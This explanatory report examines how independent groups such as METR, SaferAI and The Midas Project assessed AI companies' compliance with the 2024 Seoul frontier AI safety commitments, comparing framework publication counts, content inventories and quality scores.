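# How outside groups checked compliance with the Seoul AI safety commitments

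## What the companies promised at Seoul and what an outsider can check

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) are eight voluntary pledges that sixteen AI companies made on 21 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted. The companies promised to assess whether their most advanced models could cause severe harm, to set a limit on acceptable risk in advance, and to hold back any model that exceeded it. They also promised to publish a safety framework, a policy document explaining how they would do this, by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. No official body monitors the pledges, so independent groups did the checking.

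Jackson (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit*, listed the sixteen signatories with their home countries. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) and Zhipu.ai (China). The UK government added names to its official web page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia and Magic, both American, and MiniMax and 01.ai, both Chinese, which brought the total to twenty. None of the twenty has its headquarters in Britain. This matters for checking because the companies promised to share confidential details with their "home governments", and the British government, which keeps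 the list of signatories, is not one of them.

### The eight pledges

The full text, which the policy database AGORA archived as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), groups the pledges under three outcomes. In plain words they come to this:

| Outcome | Pledge | What each company promised |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Managing risk | I | Assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
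| | II | Set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and check whether a model has crossed them |
| | III | Describe the measures that will keep risk below the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) |
| | IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all |
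| | V | Keep investing in its ability to do all of the above |
| 2. Accountability | VI | Adhere to pledges I to V, with internal governance, staff roles and resources to match |
| 3. Transparency | VII | Publish how it carries out pledges I to VI, unless that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit; share more with trusted bodies such as its home government |
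| | VIII | Explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess its risks, its framework and its adherence to that framework |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) defines a framework as a company policy that outlines how the company manages risk and justifies why those practices keep the risk acceptable, usually through if-then rules that tie a threshold to a safeguard. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it can give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company.

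Companies give these documents different names, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Magic's AGI Readiness Policy. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A few developers had already adopted the practice before sixteen companies committed to it at Seoul.

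Several of the pledges are promises to write something down. A company that promises to "set out" thresholds or "articulate" its safeguards keeps its word by producing the text, which anyone can read. Other pledges are promises to assess models, to invest, and not to deploy a model whose risks the company cannot contain. The signatories treated publication as proof of both kinds, since they undertook to "demonstrate how they have achieved this" by publishing a framework. But a framework mostly states what a company intends to do, so it is rather poor evidence that the company has kept its promises to act.

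The wording also leaves companies a good deal of discretion. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight pledges, and the company decides what is appropriate. Because pledge VIII includes the words "if at all", a signatory could keep it by reporting that it involved no outsiders. Under pledge VII, each company makes the first judgment about whether disclosure would do too much harm. The drafters added a test of their own only for thresholds, writing that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

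### Pledge VI and its missing standard

Pledge VI concerns risk governance, meaning who in the company decides about risk, who may challenge the decision, who audits the process and what the company discloses about it. Each signatory promised to adhere to the first five pledges, including by "developing and continuously reviewing internal accountability and governance frameworks" and by "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to do so".

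Nothing in the pledge is measurable. Imagine one signatory with a board committee that can stop a release, an internal audit team and a risk executive outside the product division. Imagine another that names a single product manager as responsible for safety and has that manager review the arrangement once a year. Both have assigned roles and responsibilities. Whether either has given them "sufficient" resources depends on a yardstick that the drafters did not supply, and they did not mention independence, audit or a power of veto at all. (Six companies did accept independent audits in a White House pledge of September 2026, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.)

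Anyone judging compliance with pledge VI therefore has to take a standard from elsewhere, and the standards differ. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, drew theirs from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They divide risk governance into decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency, and look for specific arrangements such as a dedicated risk executive. METR drew its categories from what companies had written. Its "accountability" category covers stated intentions to set up internal and external oversight. A company that had only stated such intentions could satisfy METR's category and do badly on SaferAI's criteria without either result being wrong.

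In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) proposed that before a large training run, companies disclose which internal teams and outside contractors will test the model, what resources they have and how many weeks they will get. Companies could disclose this publicly or only to trusted bodies. An outsider could then compare the plan with what had happened by release. Belfield argued that this would take companies little extra work, because they already hold the information. The figures would also help outsiders judge whether testing was "sufficient", though somebody would still have to decide how many weeks are enough.

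### Four meanings of "did they comply?"

Compliance involves four questions: whether a company published a framework, whether the framework covers what the company pledged, whether it is good enough, and whether the company follows it. Less evidence is available for each question than for the one before it.

The promise to publish is the easiest to check. The evidence is a dated document on a company's website, and an insider can add almost nothing, since an unpublished policy fails the promise however good it is. Definitions are still open to argument. A checker has to decide whether a general statement on responsible AI is "focused on severe risks", as the text requires. The text also sets no separate deadline for the four late signatories, who had three days before the Paris summit. The pledges cover only "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced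 ones, so a company with weaker models might argue that it has nothing yet to assess. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, mainly checks who published and when, though it also grades what it finds. Its director, posting on the forum LessWrong as tylerjohnston, announced the group's Seoul Commitment Tracker on the day the promise fell due.

A checker can make a content inventory of a framework by recording which of the pledged elements it contains. METR mainly does this, marking nine elements as present or absent without grading them. Most of the nine roughly match something in the Seoul text; capability thresholds, for instance, correspond to pledge II, and conditions for halting development correspond to pledge IV. However, METR has no element for the promise in pledge V to keep investing. The public document may also be shorter than the one the company uses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance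 Framework*, for example, serves under European rules as the public summary of a separate Safety & Security Framework. An element missing from such a summary may well be in the full version, but only an insider or a regulator could confirm that.

Adequacy is harder to check, because an outsider needs a standard to judge the framework against as well as its text. SaferAI is the main group that addresses it, and Stelling and colleagues scored frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Outsiders can see the framework itself and whatever test results a company chooses to release. Insiders can also see the detailed threat scenarios behind a threshold, the full test results, and the security measures that protect the model. Some of this should stay private. Belfield suggested that a company state publicly whether its security is good enough to meet the Seoul commitments, and tell only its government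 which of the five RAND security levels (a scale of protection against increasingly capable attackers) it has reached. Stelling and colleagues list as a limitation of their own study that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice. A score based on them can be too low as well as too high, since a cautious company may write down less than it does.

The public evidence on the remaining issue, the companies' conduct, consists of release dates, the test reports they publish alongside their models, and their announcements. Only insiders know whether the tests ran on time, who approved the results, and whether anyone objected.

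OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows how much outsiders can learn from the public record. In August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability. Under the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The company reported that it had begun monitoring Astra for risky actions wherever the model worked as an agent, was tightening security, and was pausing internal activities that did not yet meet the new controls. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* classed the model as Critical, the first OpenAI model to get that label.

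An outsider can compare the rule with the announcements and see that a threshold led to a response, which is more than sceptics of voluntary frameworks might have expected. Whether a partial pause satisfied the rule is a separate question. In August OpenAI had not yet declared the threshold crossed, so the duty to halt had arguably not begun. The public knows of the pause only from OpenAI's account, which does not name the activities it paused or the people who let the others continue. Those details matter for pledge VI because they would show who held the authority and whether they used it.

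AI Lab Watch, a website created by a single researcher, mainly covers companies' conduct. It has a page of companies' commitments and a scorecard of their practices, but AI Lab Watch described the two as unconnected, so readers who want to know whether a company kept a promise have to compare the two themselves. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the researcher expressed doubts about the scores and called the scorecard mostly a collection of information.

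### Who set out to test the Seoul promise

Of the four groups, only The Midas Project set out to test compliance with the Seoul commitments. Its press release, which the Journal of Cyber Policy republished as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), presented the tracker as evaluating whether the sixteen original signatories had followed through. METR mentions the commitments as one reason companies wrote frameworks, then compares the frameworks with one another. SaferAI measured the frameworks that followed the summit against risk management principles independent of the Seoul text. AI Lab Watch covers company safety in general.

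The work of METR, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch is still relevant to compliance, but readers must first work out how each result relates to the Seoul pledges. A low score from SaferAI does not show that a company broke a pledge, because the company never promised to meet SaferAI's criteria. METR may mark a commitment to oversight as "present" because a company's policy has a sentence about it, even if no oversight exists yet, so the mark does not show that the company kept a pledge. Readers who want a direct verdict have little besides the Midas tracker. Even the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, relied on it for the passage on compliance in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

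## Checking whether each signatory published a framework

To check publication, an outside group has to list the signatories, look for a document from each, find out when the company published it, and decide whether it counts as a framework. The first three steps are mostly clerical. Most of the disagreement over how many companies kept the promise comes from the fourth, which requires judgment.

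Even the clerical steps are easy to get wrong. The May 2024 announcement lists sixteen companies, but the UK government's current list has twenty. The Midas Project used the sixteen and METR used the twenty, while the ITU still referred to sixteen after the other four had joined. Company names can also cause confusion. Google signed the commitments, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, issued the framework, and Zhipu.ai now goes by the name Z.ai. Framework titles vary too much to find them all with a single search phrase. For example, Cohere's is called the Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, and Nvidia's is called the Frontier AI Risk Assessment.

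Publication dates are also hard to check, because companies replace old versions of their frameworks with new ones. METR's list gives each framework's title, and for some a version number, but not the date it was first published. The list shows that xAI has a framework, but not whether xAI had one on 10 February 2025. To tell whether a company met the deadline, a reader needs a check made at the time, which The Midas Project provided.

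### METR's list and the disputed total

METR had three frameworks to compare when it first did so in August 2024. By December 2025 it had twelve, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an expert review of AI risks, companies announced more than half of the existing frameworks during 2025. That timing suggests the Seoul deadline had some effect, but it was probably not the only cause, since the European Union and California both produced rules in 2025 that call for such documents.

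Eight signatories are missing from METR's list of twelve. METR records nothing for six of them: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai. It mentions the other two, IBM and Samsung, only in a footnote, where it notes that they published "similar documents" in response to the Seoul commitments. The total therefore depends on whether a checker counts those two companies' documents as frameworks.

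| Group | METR's twelve | With IBM and Samsung added |
|---|---|---|
| All twenty signatories | 12 (60%) | 14 (70%) |
| The original sixteen | 10 (63%) | 12 (75%) |
| The four that joined in February 2025 | 2 (50%) | 2 (50%) |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) states that eight of the twenty signatories failed to honour the commitment to publish. The eight include IBM and Samsung, although both had published something in response to that commitment. Counting what they published as frameworks would raise the share of signatories that complied by ten percentage points. METR had made no finding that the two companies failed to comply. It calls its comparison "descriptive, not prescriptive", and its footnote on them reads more like a point in their favour.

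METR's footnote does not explain why the two documents were left out, and METR's criteria are not obvious from the frameworks it included. It listed Cohere's framework although, as METR notes, that framework deals with risks to Cohere's business customers, such as insecure code and discriminatory outputs. METR also found no capability thresholds in the frameworks from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, although pledge II calls for thresholds. A strict checker could exclude all three and count nine of twenty, or 45%. That would be harsh, because pledge II refers to intolerable risk and does not require companies to define it by capability. Still, the same public documents can support any total from nine to fourteen, depending on what the checker counts as a framework.

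Other counts also come to twelve, but they are not conclusive. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* counted "at least 12" companies, but it included any that had "published or announced" a framework, and an announcement alone would not have met the commitment. The result is probably best reported as twelve published, two disputed and six missing.

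### The Midas Project's tracker

The Midas Project gave each of the sixteen original signatories a letter grade. In a press release of 19 February 2025, which the Journal of Cyber Policy republished, the group reported that the highest grade was a B-, which went to Anthropic, and that six companies had earned an F. It also reported that ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise.

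According to the ITU's summary of the tracker, six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. These numbers fit the press release, since the last two groups add up to ten. But a company could apparently "fully meet" the commitments by including every component and still get a mediocre grade. The Midas Project gave no company an A, and it found risk thresholds vague and incomplete at all of them, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

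This happens because the grades measure more than publication. The group's director, Tyler Johnston, said they reflected how good the commitments were as written and, where evidence existed, how well companies had carried them out. Someone who sees only a D therefore cannot tell whether the company published late, published something weak or ignored what it had published.

The two checks gave different results for Meta and xAI. Both companies are on METR's list, so they pass a test of publication alone, but The Midas Project included them among the ten companies it judged to have fallen short in February 2025. The difference may be due to the date, the content or both. The Midas Project did not specify in its press release which components the two companies had missed, but it made clear that it did not consider putting a document online enough to fulfil the promise. Pledge VII gives some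 support to that view, since it commits companies to explaining how they carry out the other pledges.

According to the ITU's summary, ten of the original sixteen signatories had met the commitments at least in part in February 2025. Ten of the sixteen were also on METR's list in December 2025. If these are the same ten companies, then the six that had nothing acceptable at the deadline still had no framework on METR's list ten months later. This is a guess, because the press release did not name all six companies with an F, but Mistral AI at least fits the pattern.

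Johnston asked readers not to take the grades too seriously and to treat them as one opinionated assessment. That caution applies more to fine distinctions, such as a C versus a C+, than to the finding that some companies had produced nothing. Johnston concluded that both compliance and quality were much worse than hoped, and that the policies differed mostly in how vague they were.

Johnston also planned to keep the tracker up to date for the foreseeable future, but the ITU still used the February figures later in 2025. At least one of the published grades is for a policy that has since been revised. In February 2026, a year after receiving its B-, Anthropic revised its policy and dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, as Zhang and colleagues describe. Because policies can change after they are graded, it is best to cite the tracker's grades with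 their dates.

### Where the missing companies stand at the end of 2026

The best evidence on two of the six missing companies comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and a panel of seven experts grade nine AI companies. The index, based on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, records that Mistral AI and Z.ai both signed at Seoul but had published no framework more than a year after the deadline.

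Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire but has not published a plan for extreme risks from its own models. In October 2025, its chief executive signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. In its summary, the institute attributed Z.ai's rating largely to Chinese regulation and described the company's deference to government guidance as "complete passivity".

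Mistral AI did not answer the questionnaire and received the lowest overall score of the nine companies. But it has signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance with the EU's AI Act. The passages of the Code that METR reproduces require a signatory to give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework, but to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. These duties apply to companies whose models carry what the Act calls systemic risk. If Mistral AI has such a model, the AI Office may already have a framework that the public cannot read. That framework would have some value as safety practice, but it would not fulfill the company's promise at Seoul to publish one.

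Zhang and colleagues reported in June 2026 that none of the three Chinese companies had published a framework. Chinese law already requires providers of public-facing generative AI to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Those assessments mainly cover content and ordinary security, so they do not replace a framework for catastrophic risk, but they may help explain why the companies have felt little pressure to write one. As of August 2026, the transparency section of MiniMax's *Terms & Policy* mentioned no safety framework. It did include the summary of training data that EU law requires for the company's M3 model, so MiniMax evidently publishes compliance documents when it is legally obliged to.

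| Signatory | Latest recorded position | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | No published framework (Future of Life Institute) | June 2026 |
| Zhipu.ai (Z.ai) | No published framework (Future of Life Institute) | June 2026 |
| MiniMax | No published framework (Zhang and colleagues); none mentioned on its transparency page | June and August 2026 |
| 01.ai | No published framework (Zhang and colleagues) | June 2026 |
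| Inflection AI | Not among the twelve (METR) | December 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Not among the twelve (METR) | December 2025 |
| IBM and Samsung | "Similar documents", not among the twelve (METR) | December 2025 |

The evidence for Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute is a year old. For every company in the table, checkers can report only that they had found no framework by a certain date. They can't prove that none exists, because there is no official register where companies must file their frameworks, and one could be on a page that nobody has searched. But a company wrongly listed as having no framework could correct the record with a link, and the companies in the table have had a long time to do so.

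### How a publication check goes wrong

A framework counts as published even if it is thin or contains escape clauses, as Meta's and Google's did. Meta promised in its first framework to secure its most dangerous models so far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable", and Google warned in its own that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. The Future of Life Institute's grades suggest that publication alone can mean little. In the safety frameworks section of its index, xAI, which has a framework, received a D, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have none, each received a D-. The panel may have graded the two Chinese companies generously because of the rules they operate under, but the gap is still only one step.

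Checkers also have to decide whether to count drafts. Accepting them lets a company meet the deadline with a text that it has no duty to follow and may never finish. But drafts are hard to tell from finished frameworks, because almost every framework is provisional. Meta called its document a "first iteration", and Cohere called its own the "first published version". The label matters less than whether the company states that it is following the document now. Checkers should settle on a test like this before they look at any company names, since it is easy to be lenient with a company they already trust.

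A simple count also gives the same weight to companies in very different positions. Anthropic has released a long series of advanced models, while Magic promised in its policy to develop detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before deploying "frontier coding models", so part of its framework was a plan for future models. The count treats all missing frameworks alike too. A missing framework matters little if the signatory has no frontier models, but if the company builds powerful ones, the public is left without any account of how it handles their risks.

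Mistral AI is the hardest of the six to excuse on these grounds. In October 2026 it introduced Mistral Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, and presented its results under the heading "Frontier performance". The company said that the model competed with the strongest open-source models and was the best open model for critical business tasks, including cybersecurity. Cyberattacks are one of the main dangers that other companies' frameworks address. Mistral AI could reply that the Seoul definition refers to the most advanced models of any kind and that the leading closed models are still ahead, but that reply fits poorly with its own advertising.

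Checking whether a company published a framework shows almost nothing about its risk governance, the subject of pledge VI. A company passes or fails based only on whether its framework is public, regardless of whether it has strict internal controls or none.

The check covers only companies that signed the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud never signed, and the Future of Life Institute found no published framework at either. Neither is counted as a failure, although a signatory that published nothing is. The "twelve of twenty" figure therefore describes the signatories and is a poor guide to the industry as a whole.

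## Recording what the frameworks contain: METR's comparison

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's inventory of what the frameworks contain, is the main source on whether the twelve published frameworks cover what the companies pledged.

METR's comparison goes element by element. It defines each element, such as conditions for halting development, in a sentence or two and explains why it matters. It then quotes the passage in each company's framework that METR considers to contain the element, usually with a page number. For each element, a table near the front lists the companies where METR found it "present".

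This makes the marks fairly easy to audit. The December 2025 edition gives a quotation for every "present", so a reader who doubts one can judge the wording. An absence is harder to check because METR has nothing to quote, and the reader would have to search the whole framework for a passage that METR had missed.

### From three frameworks to twelve

In August 2024, METR compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found nine elements they shared. For the March 2025 edition of this comparison, METR looked for the same elements in the frameworks of nine more companies.

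METR drew the list of nine elements from the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so their full marks are expected. The list also leaves out any good idea that only a later company had. The nine later companies are a better test, and in December 2025 they had 62 of a possible 81 marks between them, or 77%.

The latest edition, dated 9 December 2025, covers the same twelve companies. It quotes the revised versions of several frameworks and adds matching passages from the EU's Code of Practice and California's Senate Bill 53. METR's online list of updates, which runs to 5 November 2026, shows no later edition. Part of the comparison is now out of date. It quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, while METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.1. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development, so its mark for that element may no longer be accurate.

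METR's separate web page, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, helps explain why IBM and Samsung are not among the twelve. According to METR, IBM summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for on-device AI. The companies had promised a framework "focused on severe risks", so this strengthens the case for counting twelve frameworks rather than fourteen, particularly for IBM.

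### The nine elements and how often they appear

| Element | What METR looks for | March 2025 | December 2025 | Companies without it in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new safeguards | 9 | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Model weight security | Measures to stop outsiders or staff from stealing the model | 11 | 11 | Naver |
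| Deployment mitigations | Limits on access or on the model's behaviour that prevent dangerous misuse | 11 | 12 | None |
| Halting deployment | A commitment to stop deploying a model if dangerous capabilities arrive before adequate safeguards | 8 | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Halting development | The same commitment for developing a model | 7 | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Capability elicitation | An intention to test models in a way that does not underestimate them | 7 | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
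| Evaluation frequency | Concrete timelines for when and how often to test | 9 | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Accountability | An intention to set up internal and external oversight | 10 | 12 | None |
| Update policy | An intention to revise the framework periodically | 12 | 12 | None |

Capability elicitation is the rarest element, and leaving it out could weaken the others. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out, and METR notes that fine-tuning, better prompts or added tools can substantially improve what a model does. Testers who don't try such methods may conclude that a model is below a threshold it has already crossed. In five companies' frameworks, METR found no stated intention to do this work, though the companies may do so anyway.

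Some elements appear in every framework partly because they are easy to include. METR counts both Naver and Anthropic as having an update policy, for instance, but Naver only stated an aim, writing that it would continuously update its framework to keep up with changing environments. Anthropic undertook to publish each new version before it took effect and to record the differences in a change log.

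Between March and December the total rose from 84 marks to 89, out of a possible 108. Most of the increase probably came from METR finding more in documents it had already read, rather than from companies improving their frameworks. Six marks changed from absent to present and one changed the other way. Four of the six gains went to Cohere, Meta and Nvidia, and METR's list of policies shows no updates to those companies' frameworks. In December, Cohere's and Meta's frameworks still carried their first-version labels.

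The other two gains went to xAI, which had replaced a draft with a finished framework. In March, METR had already marked xAI's draft as having capability thresholds, although the draft contained placeholders such as "X%" and xAI intended to choose the real figures later. xAI also had the only loss, in evaluation frequency. Meta gained that mark at the same time, so the count stayed at nine.

### Matching the elements to the Seoul pledges

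METR did not match its elements to the eight pledges. Setting its definitions beside the text archived by AGORA gives an approximate match:

| Seoul pledge | Matching elements | How well they cover it | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks | Evaluation frequency, capability elicitation | Well | Whether the company considers how people will use the model and what outside testers found |
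| II. Set thresholds | Capability thresholds | Partly | How the company chose them, who advised it, and examples of intolerable situations |
| III. Describe safeguards | Model weight security, deployment mitigations | Well | Whether the safeguards would keep risk below the thresholds |
| IV. Act when a model reaches a threshold | Halting deployment, halting development | Well | How the company will judge the risk that remains after it adds safeguards |
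| V. Keep investing | None | Not at all | The whole pledge |
| VI. Adhere to pledges I to V, with governance to match | Accountability, update policy | Partly | Whether staff and resources are sufficient |
| VII. Be transparent | Accountability | Partly | What the company withholds from the public and shares only with governments |
| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | Accountability | Partly | Whether outsiders check the framework, and the company's adherence to it, as well as the models |

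Accountability is the only element that directly concerns pledges VI, VII and VIII. A company could be credited with it for promising to publish its test results (pledge VII) without saying who has the authority to stop a release (pledge VI). The count of twelve out of twelve therefore can't show how many companies addressed each pledge.

METR's element on thresholds is narrower than the pledge, which also lets companies define thresholds using risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use a model.

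METR's comparison matches pledge IV more closely. In that pledge, the companies committed, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy" a model whose risks they could not contain. METR recorded whether each of the twelve published frameworks states conditions for halting development and for halting deployment. It found both in the frameworks of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Five others have only one of the two, and Cohere's has neither.

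The signatories also affirmed good practices outside the eight numbered pledges, such as helping users recognise AI-generated audio and images and encouraging outsiders to find and report flaws. METR's comparison has no elements for these practices, which is reasonable because it covers policies on severe risk. Even nine marks out of nine would therefore not cover everything the companies endorsed at Seoul.

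### A firm promise and a vague one: halting development

A single mark in METR's comparison can leave out a lot of detail, as it does for the conditions for halting development. METR defines this element as a commitment to halt development if capabilities of concern emerge before the company can put appropriate safeguards in place.

G42 made one of the firmest commitments. Its framework has four security levels that correspond to its capability thresholds, and if the company cannot reach the level a model needs, "further capabilities development of the model must be paused". Someone who knew the test results and the state of G42's security could work out whether the company had to pause. Microsoft's commitment was nearly as firm. It promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate, although Microsoft itself decides what is sufficient.

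Nvidia described an approach based on early detection of risks, together with "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". It did not state what would make a pause necessary, and METR found no capability thresholds in Nvidia's framework that could serve as triggers. Having a mechanism for pausing also does not commit Nvidia to using it. It is hard to think of anything Nvidia could do in developing a model that would clearly violate this statement. METR still marks the element as present for Nvidia, as it does for G42 and Microsoft, which looks generous because METR's own definition requires a commitment.

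The mark can also stay the same when the text changes, as it did for Google DeepMind. In March 2025, METR quoted a passage saying that the company's response to a risky model "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". By December the company had revised its framework, and the passage METR quoted from the new version doesn't mention halting. It lists examples of when a model would pose an acceptable risk "for further development or deployment", such as when the model's security matches what the company applies to other models with similar capabilities. The reader has to infer that development would otherwise stop. METR marked both passages "present".

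The same spread exists in other elements. METR defines evaluation frequency as "concrete timelines", and Naver's aim to test its systems every quarter fits that definition well. METR also marks Meta as having this element, but the quoted passage gives no interval. It mentions only an initial set of tests on a "first checkpoint" (an early saved version of a model), with further tests if the results warrant them.

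### Where the comparison is useful

The quotations are more valuable than the counts because a reader can quickly find what Amazon promised about dangerous models and compare it with the wording of eleven other companies. METR (2025) drew on the comparison and the EU's Code of Practice when it wrote an example framework for an imaginary developer.

Besides the nine elements, METR records which dangers each framework addresses, which shows where companies have converged. Eleven of the twelve frameworks, all but Cohere's, mention biological or chemical weapons in some form, but only six treat AI that automates AI research as a danger in its own right. A regulator could use this to see which rules would mostly confirm what companies already promise and which would require something new.

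Reading the passages side by side can also reveal differences that the table doesn't show. On biological weapons, Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon all set thresholds at roughly the point where a model could help people without specialist expertise make such weapons. The table marks xAI as having capability thresholds, but xAI's criterion is that its model must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. That rate depends on the model's safeguards as well as its knowledge, so a very capable model that usually refused would pass.

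### Why the marks do not make a ranking

Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI tie for first with all nine marks, followed by Amazon with eight, Magic with seven, xAI with six, Naver and Nvidia with five, and Cohere with four. The order at the bottom has some meaning, since Cohere's framework deals mainly with risks to its business customers and lacks much of what the others contain. But in the total, an intention to update the document counts the same as a commitment to stop building a dangerous model. The total also doesn't distinguish Anthropic from Meta, although The Midas Project gave Anthropic its highest grade and judged that Meta had not fulfilled the Seoul promise.

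METR does not present the table as a ranking, and it says the document does not represent its recommendations. It also says that a gap between a company's framework and regulatory requirements "does not necessarily indicate noncompliance". METR may have overlooked a passage, the regulation may not cover the company, the requirement may not yet be in force, or the company may keep separate compliance documents. METR wrote this about legal rules such as California's, not about the Seoul commitments, but an overlooked passage or a separate document could just as easily explain why a framework appears to lack something the commitments call for.

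METR may have overlooked a passage from Magic when listing the companies with conditions for halting deployment. Magic is not on that list, but under a different element METR quotes its promise to test any model that exceeds the current frontier of coding performance before releasing it publicly, and to ensure that it has "sufficient protective measures in place". A reader could fairly call that a condition on deployment, and it is at least as definite as Nvidia's sentence about pausing when necessary.

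## Scoring how good the frameworks are: SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI grades how good the frameworks are, whereas METR only recorded what they contain. SaferAI's grades are low. In the latest round, Anthropic came first with 34%, and seven of the twelve companies with frameworks scored 18% or less.

### Three rounds of ratings

SaferAI published its first ratings on 2 October 2024, four months before the Seoul deadline. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024) reported grades for six companies on a scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic led with 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate". SaferAI rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta and Mistral AI "very weak". It gave xAI a 0 because, according to SaferAI's founder Siméon Campos, the company had published almost nothing about risk management. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's own post about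 the ratings, defined "strong" as a grade above 4. The researchers considered all public documents, including research papers and the test reports that companies publish alongside their models.

The second round came out on 17 July 2025, covered twelve companies and used a different method. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), SaferAI scored the companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, each from 0% to 100%. Anthropic received 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The Future of Life Institute noted in its newsletter that SaferAI had found weak to very weak risk management at all twelve companies.

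The third round, apparently the most recent, is the paper by Stelling and colleagues that SaferAI's researchers first posted in December 2025 and revised in 2026. The five scores above changed by at most two points, and the companies stayed in the same order.

SaferAI gave three reasons for dropping everything except the frameworks. First, a framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something, whereas a research paper may describe a single experiment. For example, Anthropic described open-ended searches for unknown risks in a 2022 paper, but SaferAI could not tell whether the company still ran them. Second, companies publish very different amounts, so counting everything could favour the larger ones. Third, test reports vary so much in depth, even between models from one company, that SaferAI did not think it could grade them consistently.

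These are good reasons if the aim is to judge what companies have committed to do, but this approach gives no credit for safety work outside the framework. Google DeepMind correctly objected in July 2025 that the ratings did not account for all its safety efforts. Campos replied that Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies.

### Why the 2024 and 2025 scores do not make a trend

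Anthropic scored 2.2 out of 5, which converts to 44%, in 2024 and 35% nine months later, in July 2025. These scores can't show whether its risk management got better or worse, because SaferAI changed the criteria and the evidence as well as the scale, and nobody has regraded the 2024 documents under the 2025 method.

Semafor called the 2025 round "the same analysis" as the one in October 2024 and reported that Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind, which previously had twice Meta's score. Some of Meta's gain was probably real, since it published its first framework in February 2025, but some probably came from the new scoring rules, which stopped giving Google DeepMind credit for its research. The published scores don't show how much each contributed.

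Small changes in the criteria may have affected scores even within 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (July 2025) scores five companies on criteria and weights that nearly match SaferAI's. OpenAI received 90% in it for describing its danger thresholds in words for "most risks". In SaferAI's paper, the same criterion covers "all risks", and OpenAI received 50%. OpenAI had last updated its framework in April 2025, so the text was apparently the same both times. But different people may have done the scoring, so the one-word change may not explain the whole drop.

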